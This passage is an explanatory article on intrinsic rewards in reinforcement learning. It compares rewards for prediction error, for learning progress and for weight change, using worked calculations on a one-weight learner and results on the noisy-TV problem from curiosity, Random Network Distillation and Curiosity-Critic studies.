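# How the Choice of Intrinsic Reward Shapes the Behaviour of an Agent That Learns Predictions

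## The agent, its predictions and its reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Usually the task supplies the reward, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward comes from quantities inside the learning system, such as the size of its latest prediction error or how far its parameters moved in response. Designers use intrinsic rewards to make an agent explore, mostly where task rewards are rare or absent.

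*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) lists a 1990 reward for prediction error, a 1991 reward for improvements in the predictor, and a 1995 reward for the gap between an agent's beliefs before and after an observation. Later versions of all three are still in use. For example, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a paper on the behaviour of fruit flies, uses curiosity methods based on prediction error, information gain and learning progress. An agent that maximises one of these rewards can settle on a source of data that an agent maximising another abandons early, even though the definitions sound similar.

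The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, distinguish "intrinsic" from "internal". A child who does homework to get a dream job later has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. Similarly, a robot's reward for keeping its battery full is internal but not intrinsic, because it depends on what the battery reading means. A reward for surprising readings can be intrinsic because it ignores what the readings mean. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the reward may depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden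 properties of the environment.

### Two parts and the loop between them

These systems have two parts that learn. The prediction learner estimates some quantity and adjusts its weights, the numbers it stores, as data come in. The behaviour agent chooses the actions, which determine the data the prediction learner receives. Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) makes the same division between a model, M, and a controller, C. C receives an extra reward for action sequences, or "experiments", that help M compress the resulting data.

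With this division of work, each part depends on the other. Even with a flawless update rule, a prediction learner learns nothing about a dial that the camera never faces. The behaviour agent makes no predictions about the world and has only the reward to guide it, so anything the reward leaves out about the state of the predictions has no influence on where the system looks next.

A robot might have a camera that it can point at a blank wall, a gauge whose needle drifts slowly, or a screen of static. Each look yields one number, and the robot keeps a separate prediction learner for each place. The three places match three kinds of target in a simulated test that Linke, Ady and colleagues built to compare 14 intrinsic rewards in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (2019). In the test, each observation comes from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². After every step, the mean moves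 by a random amount with variance ξ² but stays between −50 and 50.

| Place | Target type | Starting mean | Noise variance σ² | Drift variance ξ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Constant | Anywhere from −50 to 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gauge | Drifter | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Static | Distractor | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The needle keeps drifting while the camera points elsewhere, and the robot is not notified. Looking has no effect on any of the three. This makes the problem a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, with one situation, several levers and no lasting effect from pulling any of them. Linke and colleagues chose it to keep other difficulties of reinforcement learning out of the comparison. When actions do have lasting effects, the predictions can become general value functions, which estimate a signal's accumulated future value, but the loop between the two parts stays the same.

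### One turn of the loop

Each prediction learner here has a single weight w, its current estimate of the mean. When an observation c arrives, the learner computes the prediction error δ and moves its weight:

δ = c − w

w ← w + αδ

The factor α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one observation moves the weight. The learner never changes its estimate if α = 0 and replaces it with the latest observation if α = 1. For values in between, w is a weighted average of past observations in which older ones count for less.

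The rule is a case of gradient descent, the standard way of training a model by small corrections. If the learner's loss on each observation is ½δ², then the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, is −δ. A step of size α against the gradient gives the update above. So for this learner the gradient norm is |δ| and the size of the weight change is α|δ|. The two differ only by the factor α, which matters a good deal when a learner adjusts its own step size, as an introspective learner does.

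Suppose that, in one pass through the loop, the robot chooses among the three directions with equal probability and looks at the gauge. Its estimate is w = 2.0 and the needle reads 2.6, so δ = 0.6. With α = 0.5, the weight moves to 2.3. The system then computes an intrinsic reward R from these quantities. If the reward is the absolute error, R = 0.6.

The last step is to update the behaviour agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Linke and colleagues mainly use the gradient bandit, a method that keeps a numerical preference for each action. The softmax function converts these preferences to probabilities, making the probability π of each action proportional to e raised to its preference. After each action, the method adds β(R − r̄)(1 − π) to the preference for that action and subtracts β(R − r̄)π from each of the others, using each action's own π. Here r̄ is a running average of past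 rewards and β is the behaviour agent's own step size. With r̄ = 0.2 and β = 0.25, the preference for the gauge rises by about 0.067 and the other two fall by about 0.033. The chance that the robot looks at the gauge next time rises from 33.3% to 35.6%, and then the loop repeats.

Only differences between rewards matter in this update, because a constant added to every reward has no effect once the running average has caught up. A place therefore attracts the robot if it offers more reward than the alternatives, even if that reward is small. The reward also depends on w, which depends on where the robot looked before, so the behaviour agent's own choices can use up the reward it pursues. If the robot had looked at the gauge again straight away, with the needle still at 2.6, the error would have been 0.3 and the reward half as large.

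The choice of bandit method seems to matter less. When Linke and colleagues repeated their first experiments with a quite different method, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, most of the differences between rewards remained.

### Error that learning can remove and noise that it cannot

An observation is the mean plus some noise, c = μ + ε, so the prediction error has two components:

δ = (μ − w) + ε

Square this and take the average over the noise. The cross term vanishes, because fresh noise has nothing to do with the current weight, and what is left is

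average of δ² = (μ − w)² + σ²

The term (μ − w)² is the reducible error, which comes from an inaccurate estimate and shrinks with better learning. The term σ² is irreducible noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove.

The wall has no noise, so with α = 0.5 each look halves the gap between the estimate and the truth. If the wall's value is 40 and the estimate starts at 0, ten looks bring the estimate within 0.04, and further looks barely change it. The static, by contrast, has a mean of zero, but even a learner that predicts exactly zero will have an average squared error of 1 for as long as the robot keeps watching.

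The gauge is harder to classify. Its readings carry no noise, so all the error is reducible, but the error comes back because each step of drift adds 0.1 to the expected squared gap. If the robot ignores an accurately predicted gauge for ten steps, the expected squared error is also 1. An error of this size can therefore come from either a neglected gauge or a screen whose mean the learner already knows perfectly. Another look at the gauge, with α = 0.5, removes three quarters of the squared gap, but another look at the screen removes nothing.

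The needle's next movement is as random as the static, but once the needle has shifted, it stays shifted. Looking at it now therefore improves the prediction for the next step, whereas one frame of static carries no information about the next frame.

Schmidhuber makes a similar point with a vision-based agent in two extreme situations. If the agent always stays in the dark, it soon predicts everything it sees, and in front of a screen of white noise it can never predict what comes next. Schmidhuber considers both situations boring because neither leaves any regularity to discover. A reward that grows with δ² nevertheless stays high in front of the screen, and the agent's resulting tendency to stay there is called the noisy TV problem.

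### A goal the agent cannot observe

The designer of the robot wants low error across all the predictions, including those for places where the robot is not currently looking. Linke and colleagues write this goal as a mean squared error over N learners and all time steps k up to the present time t:

MSE(t) = (1/t) Σₖ (1/N) Σᵢ (wₖ,ᵢ − μₖ,ᵢ)²

The formula compares each estimate with the true mean μ, so noise does not count against the learner, and a prediction of zero for the static scores perfectly. Under this formula, the robot should try all three places at first, drop the wall almost at once, drop the static when its estimate has settled near zero, and then spend most of its time on the gauge.

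The agent cannot compute this quantity, so it cannot use the negative of it as a reward, though that would be the obvious choice. On each step it observes only one of the N targets, and that observation is a noisy sample, whereas the formula uses the true mean of every target. In a simulation, the experimenters set the means and can score the agent against them afterwards, but nobody, including the designer, knows the means for a robot in a real building.

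The system could estimate the noise and subtract it, but only to a limited extent. A few hundred observations of the static would give a decent estimate of σ². Such an estimate is only good if the mean stays constant in the meantime, and the gauge's mean drifts. Linke and colleagues observe that the drifting target varies less than the noisy ones over a short window and more over a long enough one. A robot that treats all long-run variation as noise would therefore subtract the signal that should send it to the gauge. Any choice of window is a guess about how fast the world changes, and the corrected reward is still a proxy for the goal.

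Every intrinsic reward in this setting is therefore a proxy, a quantity the system can compute and that the designer hopes will rise and fall with one it cannot. However, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that agents with limited abilities often do better with a reward that differs from the designer's goal. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird forages for worms in three corridors and can see a worm only when they share a square. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 of a bird that moved at random. When Sorg and colleagues added a large reward for actions the bird had not recently taken in its current location, it ate 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that could keep track of where it had already searched ate 0.1153.

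That result is encouraging for proxies in general, but the experimenters got it by counting worms and tuning the internal reward until the count went up. The prediction goal has no equivalent count to tune against outside a simulation. Even in a simulation, some candidate rewards work poorly. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions for an agent that had to open boxes to find food. The best ones rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Some others made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time, at the expense of eating.

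*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that a proxy can fail even when the agent maximises it perfectly. In its example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and keeping a display of random digits and colours running. Inspecting loses no information, because the agent can observe the alarm either way and already knows the rule that the display follows. Yet for two standard prediction-error rewards, under any ordinary discounting of future reward, every optimal policy skips the inspection. Better training would not help, because the argument concerns exact optima. Viteri and colleagues also prove that total information gain gives a higher score to every strict improvement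 in exploration, provided that there is no discounting and that there are finitely many possible worlds, all of which the agent considers possible from the start.

### The whole objective or a bonus

An intrinsic reward can be everything the behaviour agent maximises, or it can be an addition to a task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual form of the addition:

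total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

where the scaling factor η can shrink over time. Linke and colleagues noted in 2019 that most recent work used intrinsic rewards as a bonus of this kind and that few studies had made them the main objective, which is what their own experiments do.

The two uses carry different risks. As a bonus, the intrinsic reward is meant to lead the agent to places where it might find the task reward, and Schmidhuber defends it on the assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. The risk is that the bonus continues after it has stopped being useful. A bonus of 0.01 on every step adds up to 10 over a thousand steps, ten times the value of a task reward of 1 that arrives once in that period, and a bonus that never fades may pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task. When the intrinsic reward is the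 whole objective, no other reward offsets it. If watching static brings the highest reward, the agent has no incentive to do anything else. This case is also useful for comparing definitions of intrinsic reward, because no task reward obscures the behaviour that each one produces.

The definitions of intrinsic reward fall into four families. Rewards for being wrong grow with the size of the prediction error, which is measured as |δ| or δ² for the one-weight learner. Rewards for improving grow with the fall in that error over time or after an update. Rewards for changing grow with the size of the gradient or the distance the weights move, whether or not the predictions improve. Rewards for being right grow as predictions become accurate or confident, so the agent can earn them by looking at the blank wall, which is easy to predict.

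## Rewarding prediction error

The oldest definition sets the intrinsic reward equal to the size of the prediction error. Schmidhuber proposed it in a 1990 thesis and again in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). Under this reward, the behaviour agent learns to seek out situations that the prediction learner predicts badly. The prediction learner then trains on those situations and improves, which lowers the reward, so the behaviour agent moves on to others. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber describes the agent as getting "bored" with situations that the prediction learner has learned to predict.

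This reward works as intended when the robot looks at the blank wall. With the same starting gap of 40, successive looks bring rewards of 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on. The seventh look brings only 0.625, and the total over all looks cannot exceed 80.

### Why the static never becomes boring

The static's noise, with variance σ² = 1, also keeps the weight w from settling at exactly zero, because each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old weight and adds α times a fresh reading. In the long run, the variance v of the weight therefore satisfies

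v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ²

which gives v = ασ²/(2 − α). The next reading is independent of the weight, so the two variances add:

average of δ² = σ² + ασ²/(2 − α) = 2σ²/(2 − α)

This formula does not depend on the number of looks. With α = 0.5, the average squared error is 1.33 and the average absolute error is about 0.92. A smaller step size makes the weight fluctuate less, but the averages fall only to 1 and about 0.80 as α approaches zero. At 0.92 per look, the robot needs 87 looks at the static to earn as much reward as it could ever get from the wall, and it can keep earning at that rate afterwards.

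This reward gives the robot little reason to watch the gauge, which it ought to watch most. A robot that looks at the gauge on every step keeps the error small and earns an average of only 0.29 per look. A look at the gauge earns as much as a look at the static only if the robot checks the gauge once every ten steps, which gives the needle time to drift. Once the robot has learned to predict the wall, the regular schedule that earns the most absolute error looks at the gauge about once in 40 steps and at the static the rest of the time.

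In the second 1991 paper, Schmidhuber recognised that rewarding prediction error draws the agent to unpredictable places. He also recognised that some regularities are learnable but very hard, and that this reward gives the agent no reason to start with the easier ones. He proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead. But improvement is harder to measure in a large neural network, and much of the later work kept the error as the reward and changed what the learner had to predict.

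### Predicting features instead of pixels

The robot predicts one number per look, whereas a camera image contains thousands of pixels. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict the position of every leaf, so a reward for pixel error keeps it watching, even though the leaves do not affect it. The paper divides the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it does not control and that do not affect it. A good set of features would represent the first two and leave out the third.

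Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, tries to learn such features by having a network infer the agent's own actions. It has three parts. An encoder φ turns each image s into a list of features. An inverse model g sees the features before and after a step and guesses which action a the agent took:

guessed action = g(φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁))

Training on this guess shapes the encoder. A forward model f then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the reward is the forward model's error:

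R = (η/2) ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences over all features, and η is a scaling factor. The leaves move in the same way whichever action the agent takes, so they do not help the inverse model, and training does not push the encoder to represent them.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the agent received a task reward of 1 for finding a vest 270 steps away. Without added noise, the module and a version that predicted pixels both learned the task. When white noise replaced 40% of every image, the module achieved a perfect score and the pixel version did poorly. When the images were clean but the agent started 350 steps from the vest, the module succeeded in two of three runs and the pixel version in none.

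The noise test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went. It raised the pixel error by roughly the same amount everywhere, which hides the differences between places but does not make any one place more attractive. A television in one room would raise the error mainly in that room, and so could attract the agent to it.

The filter may also remove information about things that can affect the agent. An agent can often infer its own action without representing the other driver's vehicle, so training does not guarantee that the features will represent that vehicle.

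A reward for error can also run out too early. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent by curiosity alone on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training there, again by curiosity alone, the average fell to 97. They explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly deteriorated.

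### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In 2018, it was still unclear how far an agent could get with prediction error as its only reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested this in 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two robot simulations, a two-player version of *Pong* and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended. Withholding the end signal matters because it can reveal what the task is. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that earns 1 for each step it stays alive will score well.

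The reward was the surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the forward model assigned to the features that came next. If the model's predictions are Gaussians with fixed variance, this is equivalent to the squared error. Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features and judged each by whether it was stable (unchanged during training), compact (free of irrelevant detail) and sufficient (retaining what matters).

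| Features | Origin | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random | A network with random weights that never change | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | A network that learns to compress and rebuild images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | A network that learns to infer the agent's action, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module | No | Yes | Maybe |

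Pixels worked badly in every environment. The autoencoder did well but was somewhat unstable, so the full Atari comparison used only random and inverse-dynamics features. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the games, but they seemed to transfer better. With either kind of features, agents trained on the first *Mario* level carried some skill over to a similar level, but only inverse-dynamics features helped on a level with a different colour scheme.

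Beating a random player is easy, but some agents did far better than that. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the *Mario* agent discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest this happened because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so the score and the prediction error often rise together. In *Breakout*, each broken brick creates a less familiar pattern, while losing returns the agent to a starting screen it can already predict.

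According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, an agent rewarded for prediction error in *Pong* tried to prolong the rallies instead of beating the built-in opponent. In *Bowling*, the curious agent outscored agents trained directly on a clipped version of the score, probably because a strike sets off a flashing scoreboard that is hard to predict. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

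Burda and colleagues did not see agents become stuck on noise in these games, so they built a test for it. They used a nine-room maze with a task reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. With the task reward alone, it never found the goal. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

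A difference in the noise can explain why the result for inverse-dynamics features seems to contradict the *Doom* test. The white noise in *Doom* revealed nothing about the agent's actions. The television changed when the agent chose to change it, so a new picture is good evidence of which action the agent took. Training the encoder to infer actions therefore encourages it to represent the screen, and its unpredictable pictures enter the features.

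### Predicting the output of a random network

A similar trap appeared by accident a few months later. Atari experiments often use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one, so that agents cannot memorise a fixed sequence of moves. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) added a reward for forward-model error to the game score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because of sticky actions, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary, so each attempt produced an error that learning could not remove. Its average final score was 400, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without any bonus.

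Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

- The learner has seen too few similar examples.
- The target is random.
- The learner lacks necessary information or is too simple to represent the answer.
- The training process fails to find the best available predictor.

Only the first is a good reason to explore. The second and third can keep the error high no matter how much data the agent collects. Because of the third, even a perfectly regular process can act as a noisy TV if the learner cannot represent it.

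Random Network Distillation is designed to remove the second and third causes. It starts with a target network f, whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output for every image x that the agent encounters. The reward is the remaining difference:

R = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same image, and the second network can represent it. Neural networks usually make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image. Because the method does not predict what happens next, the rewards for both rooms become small once the rooms are familiar, even though the agent can be uncertain at the boundary which room it will see.

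In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this bonus raised the average final score to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. Without any task reward, the agent still found more than half of the 24 rooms. When it did receive task rewards, it collected all those it could obtain reliably and then often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, so the prediction error in those states stays high.

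Later work criticised the use of random targets. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks: the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network, and its reward disappears as the second network learns to generalise. Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, in *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, found that the method neither measures novelty accurately nor maximises it well, so its good scores need another explanation.

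*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to predict future features produced by a slowly updated copy of its own encoder. The agent outperformed both the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation on the ten hardest Atari games for exploration. Freezing the copy at its random starting weights sharply reduced performance. Both versions rewarded prediction error, so the difference came from the prediction target. However, the Atari evaluation did not use sticky actions, so it provides little evidence about how the agent handles noise.

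### Noise that is present and noise on demand

OpenAI wrote in a 2018 article that its design choices made Random Network Distillation "immune to the noisy-TV problem". This is true when the randomness lies in the choice of the next familiar image, but not always when it lies inside the image. The robot's static screen gives one number per look, so the second network would soon learn the target's output over the range of likely readings, and the reward would fade. A screen with 200 black or white pixels has about 10⁶⁰ possible frames, so almost every frame is new, and the reward can fade only if the second network generalises to frames it has never seen.

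Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested a screen of this size in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started in the noisy half. After 35,000 steps, they measured the prediction learner's error on the learnable half.

| Behaviour | Final error on learnable cells |
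|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random Network Distillation on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Random Network Distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |

A learner that predicted one half for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so rewarding the agent for prediction error left its learner with essentially no ability to predict the learnable half. Random Network Distillation did almost as badly with the pixels as input. With the agent's position as input, it avoided this problem because positions repeat and the noise did not affect the reward, but it did little better than random movement. The experimenters could supply a noise-free input because they had built the grid, whereas a robot with only a camera would first have to identify the noise in its input.

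*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested noise that the agent can switch on. In its version of *MountainCar*, a simulation of a car in a valley, the agent had an extra control. Setting it above zero froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The study divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. Adding the control reduced coverage from 90.9% to 12.8% for curiosity with inverse-dynamics features, and from 45.5% to 28.0% for Random Network Distillation. Random Network Distillation lost less coverage, but it had explored only half as much without the control.

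Hou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of noise in a 3D maze. In one version, a wall always displayed random pixels. In the other, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The existing methods did worse in both versions than in the maze without noise, especially when the agent could trigger the noise itself. One likely reason is that the agent could stand idle anywhere, but had to go to the noisy wall and face it to get any reward from it.

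Both papers propose rewarding improvement as the solution. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on agents built on language models, calls the noisy TV the well-known difficulty with rewarding surprise.

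## Rewarding improvement in prediction

The robot's average error on the static stays at about 0.92 however long it watches. A reward for reducing error should therefore fade in front of the screen, but whether it does depends on how the system measures the reduction. Several formulas are called "error reduction" or "learning progress", and with some of them the robot can keep earning reward from the static forever.

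### Expected error instead of single errors

In Schmidhuber's second 1991 paper, a separate "confidence module" receives the same input as the prediction learner and estimates how large that learner's error will be. After each observation, the module revises its estimate. The reward is the amount by which this estimate falls, rather than the difference between two actual errors. If the estimate rises, the reward is negative.

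For one of the robot's three places, let m be the module's estimate of the absolute error and λ its step size:

m ← m + λ(|δ| − m)

R = (m before) − (m after) = λ(m − |δ|)

The robot earns reward when its error is smaller than m, the module's estimate of that error. On the static, the error is sometimes above m and sometimes below it, so the rewards average zero once m has settled near 0.92. Without discounting, the rewards from one place add up to the first estimate minus the last, because the estimates in between cancel. The total reward from a place therefore cannot exceed its first estimate.

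Schmidhuber tested an agent rewarded for improving its predictions in a simulated world of 100 states. The world's reactions to the agent were partly random. The squared error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The paper does not compare this reward with a reward for raw error.

In a variant, another network learns the average change that an update makes to the learner's prediction, and the reward is the absolute value of that average. Upward and downward changes cancel on the static, so this reward fades too. If the system took the absolute value of each change before averaging, the changes would not cancel, and the system would be rewarding the robot for weight change.

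### Comparing like with like

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) addresses a problem with measuring progress when a robot has several activities. Some earlier systems compared the average error over recent steps with the average a little earlier, regardless of what the robot was doing. If the camera turns from the static to a wall that the robot can already predict, the error drops from about 0.92 to zero, and such a system counts the drop as progress although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that this makes behaviour unstable, because the robot seeks out switches between activities.

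Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, measures progress separately for each kind of situation. It begins with one region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region contains too many examples, the method cuts it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own prediction learner and its own list of squared errors. With the usual settings, the reward is

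progress = (mean of the 26 errors up to 15 examples ago) − (mean of the latest 26 errors)

The robot measures progress in each region using only examples from that region, so it can leave and return without distorting the measurement. Except when it acts at random, it chooses the action whose region has shown the most recent progress.

In one simulation, a two-wheeled robot had to predict its distance from a toy while choosing its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound. Sounds in one range made the toy move at random, and sounds in another made it jump to the robot. In the remaining range the toy stood still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, which was the easiest case to predict. It then moved on to the case that depended on the wheels, and it rarely used the random range. Over 100 repetitions,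 it learned the effect of the wheels about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. However, in a typical run it was behind the random robot for about the first 3,000 actions, because it was concentrating on the easy case.

Averaging over windows reduces the influence of chance but does not remove it. If the one-weight learner with α = 0.5 watched the static, this measure of progress would average zero, but a typical value would be about 0.4 above or below zero. For a while, the agent could therefore treat the static as worth visiting.

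### One name, several formulas

Linke and colleagues include both ideas in their comparison of rewards, but with absolute values. Their "Error Reduction" is |δₜ₋₁ − δₜ|, the size of the change from one error to the next. Their "Error Derivative" is the absolute value of a windowed difference like the one above. The agent therefore receives as much reward for a rise in error as for an equal fall. Linke and colleagues say that this turns a measure of progress into a measure of the amount of learning, and they advise care because designers probably do not want to reward an agent when its predictions get worse.

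The table shows the results for the one-weight learner with α = 0.5. The robot's initial estimate for the wall is off by 40. The figures for the gauge and the static are long-run averages, each for a robot that looks at nothing else.

| Reward | Formula | Wall, total | Gauge, per look | Static, per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | \|δₜ\| | 80 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Successive errors, signed | \|δₜ₋₁\| − \|δₜ\| | 40 | 0 | 0 |
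| Successive errors, absolute | \|δₜ₋₁ − δₜ\| | 40 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| Same observation, before and after the update | \|δₜ\| − (1 − α)\|δₜ\| | 40 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Rewarding the absolute difference between successive errors makes the static more attractive than rewarding the plain error does. One reason is that the errors have signs, so a move from +1 to −1 counts as a change of 2 even though the prediction is just as bad. Computing the reward over windows of errors helps only partly. With the window lengths of Oudeyer and colleagues, the absolute version of the windowed reward, which uses squared errors, would average about 0.34 on the static and 0.04 on the gauge.

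The signed versions solve the problem of the static, but they also remove the reward for watching the gauge. The needle's drift increases the error as fast as learning reduces it, so the signed rewards average zero in the long run. This is a serious drawback for a robot whose job is to track the gauge. Linke and colleagues found that rewards requiring improvement can lead to worse behaviour when the targets keep moving.

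### Training on the frame that judges the learner

The formula in the table's last row is the simplest reading of "improvement", and later papers often treat it as Schmidhuber's. The system measures the error on an observation, updates the learner, and then measures the error on the same observation again. For the one-weight learner, the new weight is w′ = w + αδ, so the remaining error is

c − w′ = c − w − αδ = (1 − α)δ

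and the reward is

R = |δ| − (1 − α)|δ| = α|δ|

An agent can be rewarded for how much its error on a sample drops after it updates on that sample. This reward is positive whenever there is any error, so with a fixed step size α it never fades on noise. If the reward uses squared errors, it equals α(2 − α)δ², where δ is the prediction error before the update. Its long-run average on noise with variance σ² is exactly 2ασ².

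Suppose the robot's estimate for the static is 0.2 and the screen shows 1.2. The error is 1, and the update moves the estimate to 0.7. The error on the same frame drops by 0.5, so the robot earns a reward of 0.5. But the true mean is zero, so the robot was rewarded for an update that made its prediction worse, moving the estimate from 0.2 away from the mean to 0.7 away.

If every place has the same α, this reward is the absolute error multiplied by a constant, so both rank the places in the same order. With α = 1, the two rewards are identical. Oudeyer and colleagues made the related objection in 2007 that a before-and-after comparison cannot work for a learner that memorises each example in one go, and is sensitive to chance even for a slower learner.

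The problem comes from using the same frame for training and testing. On a fresh frame of static, the old weight and the new one would predict equally well on average once the learner had settled. Two recent attempts to fix the reward deal with this problem differently.

### Subtracting a noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang base their Curiosity-Critic method on a broader measure of improvement. After each update, they would like to retest the model on everything it has seen so far:

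Rₜ = sum over all t′ ≤ t of [eₜ′(θₜ) − eₜ′(θₜ₊₁)]

Here θₜ stands for the model's weights at step t, and eₜ′(θ) is the error that a model with weights θ makes on the observation from step t′. An update that improved the prediction of the newest observation but worsened older ones would earn little reward. The computation needed to retest the model on past observations grows with the square of the number of steps, which makes the formula impractical.

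The method avoids the cost by adding up the rewards over the whole run and grouping them by observation. Suppose the model's error on one observation goes from 5 to 3, then to 4 and finally to 1. The improvements are 2, −1 and 3, which add up to 4, the first error minus the last. The same cancellation happens for every observation, so the total for the run does not change if the reward at each step is

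Rₜ = eₜ(θₜ) − eₜ(θ at the end of training)

The result is exact only without discounting. With a discount factor below 1, a term that depends on the whole history remains, and it shrinks to zero as the factor approaches 1.

The final error is not available during training, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the noise floor, the average error that a fully trained model would still make in the same situation. This floor is zero for the wall and about 0.80 for the static, which is the average distance of a reading from the mean. Subtracting the floor leaves the error that learning can still remove. The formula becomes the ordinary reward for prediction error if the floor is set to zero, and the same-observation reward, α|δ|, if the floor is set to the error just after the update.

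A small second network, the critic, learns to estimate the floor. At each step, the model predicts the observation and then updates. The system measures the model's remaining error on that observation and trains the critic to predict this error from the agent's location. The reward is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate, with negative values set to zero.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in their half-noisy 30 by 30 grid. The results below are averages over five random seeds.

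| Behaviour | Final error on learnable cells | Share of late steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Reward for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Same-observation improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Random movement | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic as a network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise floor supplied (oracle) | 1.74 | 95.3% |

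The same-observation reward did worse than random movement, as expected from the one-weight calculation, but far better than the reward for raw error. The critic network gave the best result of any method without access to the true floor. With the critic, the error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for the same-observation reward.

Time spent in the learnable half does not by itself explain the errors. The agent with the lookup-table critic spent less time there than the randomly moving agent but ended with a better model. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent more time there than the random agent but ended with more than twice the random agent's error. The order in which an agent visits the cells, or how evenly it covers them, presumably also matters.

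The experiment also did not test the derivation directly. The derivation concerns the undiscounted total reward over a whole run, but the agent in the grid did not plan ahead. It moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest running average of past rewards, except for the 30% of the time when it moved at random. The experiment shows that the reward is useful as an immediate signal, but not what an agent would do if it maximised the total.

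### How much reward the critic leaves on noise

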